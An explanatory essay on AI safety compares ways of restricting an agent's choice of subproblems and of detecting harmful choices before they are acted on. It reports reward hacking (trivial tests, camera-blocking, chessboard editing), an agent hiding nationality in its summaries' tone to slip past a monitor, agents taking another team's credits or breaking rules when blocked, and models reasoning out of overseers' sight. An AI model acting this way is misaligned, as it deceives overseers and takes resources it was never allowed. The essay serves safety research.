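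Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, players have to drive out of a valley to a finishing line, but the score rewarded the car for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, players can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three games, agents that maximised the score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better than those agents.

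However, the quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and the clear improvement there came with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain this. Carey had 3,835 recorded runs of Hopper but only 380 of pinball, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games.

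### Penalties for side effects

An agent with an impact penalty may choose any subproblem but loses points for changing the world more than it has to. Developers hope that "large effect" will be easier to define than "bad effect". Suppose an agent has to build a house for a homeless family. A general penalty might stop it from pulling down the neighbours' houses for materials, even if no rule specifically prohibits that.

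Taylor and colleagues describe a version by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The developers choose features that summarise the state of the world. The agent predicts what those features would be if it carried out its plan and if it did nothing, and the penalty grows with the difference. The main flaw is that the penalty also covers effects people want. For example, a family that moves into a new house changes its own life and the local economy, so the agent could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out.

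One possible fix is to exempt any effects that follow from achieving the goal. This would exempt the family's better life, which follows from having the house, but not the destruction of the neighbours' houses. But if the new house is badly designed and collapses, the collapse would also be exempt, because it too follows from having the house.

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner helped develop, measures something else: how much an action changes the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. The developers pick *n* auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary, and replace the ordinary reward *R* with:

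*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty depends on the size of the change, not its direction, the agent loses points for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The penalty is therefore a fairly direct attempt to discourage the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts.

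Suppose White is considering getting the camera technician's password. The password would increase White's chance of a recorded win by 0.3 and change its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals by 0.5 on average. With λ = 1, White loses 0.2 overall (0.3 − 0.5) and doesn't ask for the password. With λ = 0.5, it gains 0.05 (0.3 − 0.25) and asks for it. Developers therefore have to set λ high enough to deter such actions without knowing which ones the agent will have the chance to take.

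A high λ also discourages useful subgoals such as earning money, learning a skill and building a tool, because they all increase what an agent can do. An agent with a strong penalty might do none of them. The penalty would also have applied to the tools that models built to break into AISI's network.

The formula can also miss harm to other people. If White could alter the footage without gaining any lasting access, its opponent would lose unfairly, but White's other abilities would hardly change. An agent that tries very hard to keep its penalty low may cause other problems. Yudkowsky mentions agents that freeze everything around them, edit people's brains so that nobody notices what has changed, or cancel out the good they were supposed to do.

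### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an action for everything it leads to, so an agent can learn a long plan that nobody understands if the plan ends in a high score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns to maximise only:

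immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made before anyone sees the results, of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. If the 11th-century observers had trained a MONA agent to cool a house, it would have learned to channel river water rather than look for copper tubing.

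Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on proper tests that neither agent had seen.

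In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The correct answers matched nationality every time and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The model got 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, so its best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

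The ordinary agent scored more than 0.4, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For instance, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

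The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated this way in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

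That last result is a best case for MONA, because the approval came from a calculation with the right way to do the job built in. Heath replaced it with approval from a model trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never cheated but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems plausible, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones lasted about a million. An agent that rarely gets anything done also has few opportunities to cheat, so the experiment doesn't yet show how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

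The approval must not depend on what happens. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating. An agent can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. It may also pursue harmful plans because of something it learned earlier, even if MONA doesn't reward them.

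A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If the overseer can accurately judge how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that always picks the action with the best prospects will do at least as well as the expert. But it gives up plans whose value nobody can see in advance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move. Partly for this reason, they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

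### Limits in ordinary language

Developers can also tell an agent in words what its job includes and what it must leave alone. Such an instruction has to convey a lot. In Yudkowsky's example, "just paint all cars pink", the agent has to understand, as a person would from the word "just", that it shouldn't paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or build another AI that goes on painting afterwards.

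Christiano would have an agent treat the user's request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The agent would also learn to avoid large side effects, because people reject plans that have them. Yudkowsky is less confident that learning will solve problems like this, and would like researchers to solve the hardest ones directly.

The office tasks described earlier give both of them some support. Clear rules and reminders made models less likely to take the shortcut, but some models still broke clear rules when the official route was blocked. A rule in plain language works well for acts similar to the one it forbids, because the agent can work out its purpose. But it offers no guarantee, unlike a quantilizer's bound, and it depends on training having made the agent willing to follow it.

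An agent that obeys restrictions on its subproblems leaves some jobs undone. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped after reporting that it was short of credits. A person with the authority to approve a transfer could then have finished the job.

### How much useful work each restriction gives up

The bound that stops a quantilizer from causing rare disasters also prevents it from using rare good ideas. AlphaGo's 37th move, for example, was both very surprising and very good. If an expert would have played it once in 10,000 games, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that imitated experts would play it at most once in 100.

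| Restriction | Would it allow the 37th move? | Useful work it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Yes | Very little |
| Permitted list | Only if the examples include similar moves | Anything unlike the examples |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | At most one time in 100 | Anything people would almost never do |
| Impact penalty | Yes, since it affects only the board | Plans that need new tools, money or access |
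| MONA | Very unlikely | Steps whose value the overseer can't see |
| Limits in ordinary language | Yes | Jobs that can't be done within the limits |

The restrictions that reduce an agent's usefulness least also protect least against means that nobody has thought of. Permitted lists, quantilizers and MONA protect better, but only by keeping the agent close to what people already do or understand. An agent that books travel loses almost nothing by using ordinary human methods, but one that looks for a new drug could lose most of its value. The same tradeoff would apply to Drexler's services with fixed tasks and budgets whenever someone wanted a service to do something new.

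A better restriction might be possible, because useful and harmful surprises can differ in ways that a restriction could detect. Impact penalties are an attempt at this. They discourage an agent from taking over the cameras without penalising a brilliant move in Go. Whether any penalty can make this distinction reliably in a rich domain is an open question.

An experiment could compare the restrictions. Taylor and colleagues suggested building video games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, and looking for agents that score well without using them. Researchers could extend this to realistic office and coding tasks. Each task would have an unusual but harmless solution and a harmful shortcut, and in some tasks the ordinary solution wouldn't work. The people who set up the restrictions wouldn't know what the shortcuts were. The researchers would run the same agent under each restriction,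 at several strengths, and count how often it used the harmless solution and how often it took the shortcut. At any given rate of harm, the best restriction would preserve the most useful work.

They would then repeat the experiment with a more capable agent and the same restrictions. If the new agent took more harmful shortcuts, that would support the view that any restriction people write has gaps they can't foresee. If it solved more tasks and did no more harm, developers would have good reason to think they can restrict an agent's choice of subproblems without knowing in advance what it will choose.

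## Can a chosen subproblem be seen before it is acted on?

A developer who can't restrict an agent's choice of subproblems could still try to notice a bad choice before the agent acts on it. When GLM-5.1 took cloud credits from another team in the office tasks, it must have chosen to do so at least a moment before it moved any. Signs of such a choice might appear in the plan an agent submits, the reasoning it writes as it works, the activity of its network, or what it has learned about the world. People can also examine the system's design before any of these exist.

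### Approving a way of deciding

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they had good reason to let it play Kasparov. Knowing how it searched possible continuations justified their belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Vingean reflection* to explain the title term, which means reasoning about a thinking system without being able to predict its exact outputs. An agent that designs a successor or rewrites its own code has to reason this way. So does a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She doesn't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

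Research on agents that build successors like themselves makes this a rule. The designer may rely only on general statements about the successor's actions, such as "whatever it does, it will first have proved that the action is safe", and not on a list of those actions.

General statements can rule out subproblems that nobody has thought of. If the organisers of the chess tournament could prove that White's program affects the world only by sending legal moves, they wouldn't need to imagine the forged email to the camera technician. The proof wouldn't show them which subproblem White had chosen, but they wouldn't need to know, as long as the property they proved covered everything they cared about. Some properties, such as "harms nobody", are harder to define than "sends only legal moves".

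People also have to be able to read the design. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves, but the developers of a neural network write a training procedure, which produces the network's way of deciding. They can't look up how the network decides, just as a chess teacher can't look up how a pupil picks her moves.

### Recovering the agent's model of the world

Developers may be able to find out what a trained agent has learned about its surroundings, even if nobody designed it to have a model of them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, and that an observer can recover it from the agent's behaviour.

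The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal. It receives goals made of up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was trained or built.

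If *P̂* is the observer's estimate of *P*, then for *n* greater than 1:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that can carry out long plans must have an accurate model, even if it often fails. For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of one half, the model's error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one with goals of 501 steps must still have a model accurate to within 0.1.

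To recover the model, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals and watches which half it pursues. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door seven times in ten. The observer tells the agent to press a blue or red button, then pull the lever ten times. If the agent presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses red when *k* is 6 or less and blue when *k* is 7 or more, because the door is more likely than not to open seven times or fewer, but not six times or fewer. The observer can tell from where the agent switches that the probability is about 0.7, without seeing the door.

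Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. A second theorem shows that such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. The guarantee may therefore not cover agents trained with short horizons and an overseer's approval, as in MONA.

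To work out an agent's plan, an observer needs the agent's goal as well as an accurate model of the world. The recovery method can't supply the goal, because it starts by giving the agent goals and assumes that the agent pursues them. White's model of the tournament might include the fact that staff usually answer messages from their employer, but so might a harmless office assistant's model. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it for planning.

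The recovered model could help an observer who has a copy of the agent. A copy is hard to run without realistic responses to its actions, and the model could supply them. The observer could then give the copy the agent's real task and see which subproblems it takes on inside the model. This should work quite well in a small, fully visible environment.

It would be much harder in the tournament room, where White can't see what the technician is thinking. An environment with a million states and 50 actions has 5 × 10^13 transition probabilities, far too many to recover one at a time. The recovered model can also be badly wrong about rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, then even with a perfect agent and *n* = 51, the estimate is only guaranteed to lie between zero and about 0.7%. A fault in the tournament clock might be that rare, and White's whole plan could depend on it.

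The theorem complicates the view that real systems keep to a narrow set of means. The proof requires only that the agent succeed at a small set of simple goals, but the model it must learn to do so contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. So developers can't assume that an agent trained on a few kinds of task knows only what is useful for those tasks.

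### Reading the next moves from a network

Since the recovery method uses only behaviour, it can miss information that an agent has but uses badly. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

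Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares in size, and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

One set of probes was meant to reconstruct the map from the activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually found the areas around the agent and the goal but was imprecise about the exact squares, and it often missed walls. Its top prediction for either position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

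This blurred map helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe reconstructed. An observer could use such a comparison to distinguish an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings from one that is pursuing a different goal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from just after the model had finished reasoning, and 42% using activations from before, compared with 25% for random guesses. At best, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but the predicted sequence would still usually be wrong. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to predict from the activations, while making the rest of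 the route harder to predict.

The model also sometimes picked up keys that did not help it reach its goal. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

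Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model resembles the agent that came to value keys more than chests, except that it probably picked up the habit from text. Attraction to a familiar object would look the same from outside, so the model may never have treated the key as a subgoal. Either way, an observer who knew the goal and could calculate the shortest route would not have predicted the detour.

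The experiments didn't test whether a probe could have predicted the detour. The probes were used on grids without keys, and the map probe had no category for one. Probes have a general weakness here, because somebody has to decide what each one should detect. An observer could train a probe to detect "is about to fetch the key" only after thinking of keys.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information where the probe finds it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations in one layer at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. They could change its behaviour only by altering every layer at once, at other points in the input.

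### Approving a written plan

The most direct way to learn an agent's subproblems is to make it write them down and wait for permission before acting. This needs no access to the network, and it works well when the person reading the plan understands the job. For example, a travel agent could check a proposed itinerary in a few minutes.

Approval fails when the approver can't judge why a step would work, because it is then hard to judge whether the step is harmful. Suppose our 11th-century observers had to approve the engineer's plan to cool a house, which calls for a gas with a suitable boiling point. Several gases would do, and some early refrigerators used sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, both of which are poisonous. Observers who don't know what the gas is for, or that it might leak, can't tell whether the plan is safe.

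Richens and colleagues mention this problem of a supervisor who knows less about the world than the agent, and hope that recovered models will help. The supervisor could run the proposed plan through the agent's own model and look at the predicted results. The observers might then see people in the house falling ill and reject the gas without understanding refrigeration. They would still have to know which results to look for, and the model would have to represent illness. Rejecting every step that nobody can explain would be safer, but it has the same drawback as MONA.

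Plans also leave out details and change during the work. "Obtain the camera footage" could mean asking politely for it or using a stolen password. In the office tasks, the agent mostly took shortcuts after trying the official route, so a manager who approved the plan at the start would probably have seen nothing wrong with it. To catch such changes, the agent would have to submit a new plan whenever it met an obstacle. This might be practical for a job with three obstacles, but with 300, people would soon stop reading the plans carefully.

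### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a choice that no plan mentions. For example, before o1-preview edited the chessboard, it wrote that its task was not necessarily to win fairly. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

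Researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes called visible reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

The text is informative because an ordinary language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces. If a problem takes more sequential steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the subproblems appear in the text. As a model becomes able to do more computation without writing, it has to write down fewer intermediate results.

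In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied what drives this change by measuring how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and also with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

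Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Figures that OpenAI published for its own models show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. If the improvement is real, the finding by Wang and colleagues implies that unwritten reasoning should have improved sharply over the same period.

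In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on how oversight might degrade, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, the institute's tests of new models showed that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

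*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the tests GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took. Recent models were also better at controlling what they wrote when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

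A student who worked for 40 minutes would write a page or more of intermediate steps, which are the subproblems an observer would want to see. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed much longer, 15 hours, to take control of the institute's simulated company network, and work on that scale still leaves a long record of text and commands. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute considers monitoring useful for this reason, especially when the behaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. The institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

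How much an observer loses therefore depends on how much thinking the harmful choice requires. Inventing a new way into a hardened network may take hours, so some of the thinking will probably still appear in writing. But deciding to take another team's credits takes almost no thought. A model that can silently solve a 40-minute problem could easily make that decision without writing about it, and the first visible sign would be the transfer of credits.

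Training might restore some of the monitorability that is being lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It measures this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without that problem.

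Such reasoning would help people see a subproblem in advance even if the model had made its decision silently, because an accurate announcement still gives people time to intervene. But mutual information is an average over everything the model does, so it provides very little reward for disclosing rare harmful choices, which are the ones people most want to know about. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, reasoning that always revealed it would add at most about 0.0015 bits of information per answer.

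### Forecasts made just before the agent acts

Researchers could compare these sources of evidence by adapting the test in which specialists list an agent's possible means beforehand. They would pause the agent just before it acts and ask people to name the next subproblem. One group would see only the goal and the tools. Other groups would also see the agent's plan, its written reasoning or the output of probes. If the first group predicted 40 of 100 subproblems and the group with the reasoning predicted 85, the reasoning would have helped people predict 45 more.

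The tasks should include some where the agent knows much more than the forecasters, and some where the harmful choice takes hardly any thought. The researchers should score unlisted kinds of subproblem separately and pause agents at random moments, so that a pause isn't a clue that something is about to happen.

Laboratory tasks alone may not be enough. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Developers could apply the same method to recordings of real work, hiding everything after a certain point and asking forecasters what came next.

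The results would need updating for each new model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every leading developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes as they get better at predicting text, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate, before the next model is tested, how much it will be able to do without writing its reasoning down. If forecasters who read the written reasoning kept their advantage as that ability grew, people could keep relying on the written reasoning to catch bad subproblems in time. If the advantage shrank towards zero, developers would need probes that can detect choices nobody has defined, or would have to keep agents from taking actions that people can't undo.
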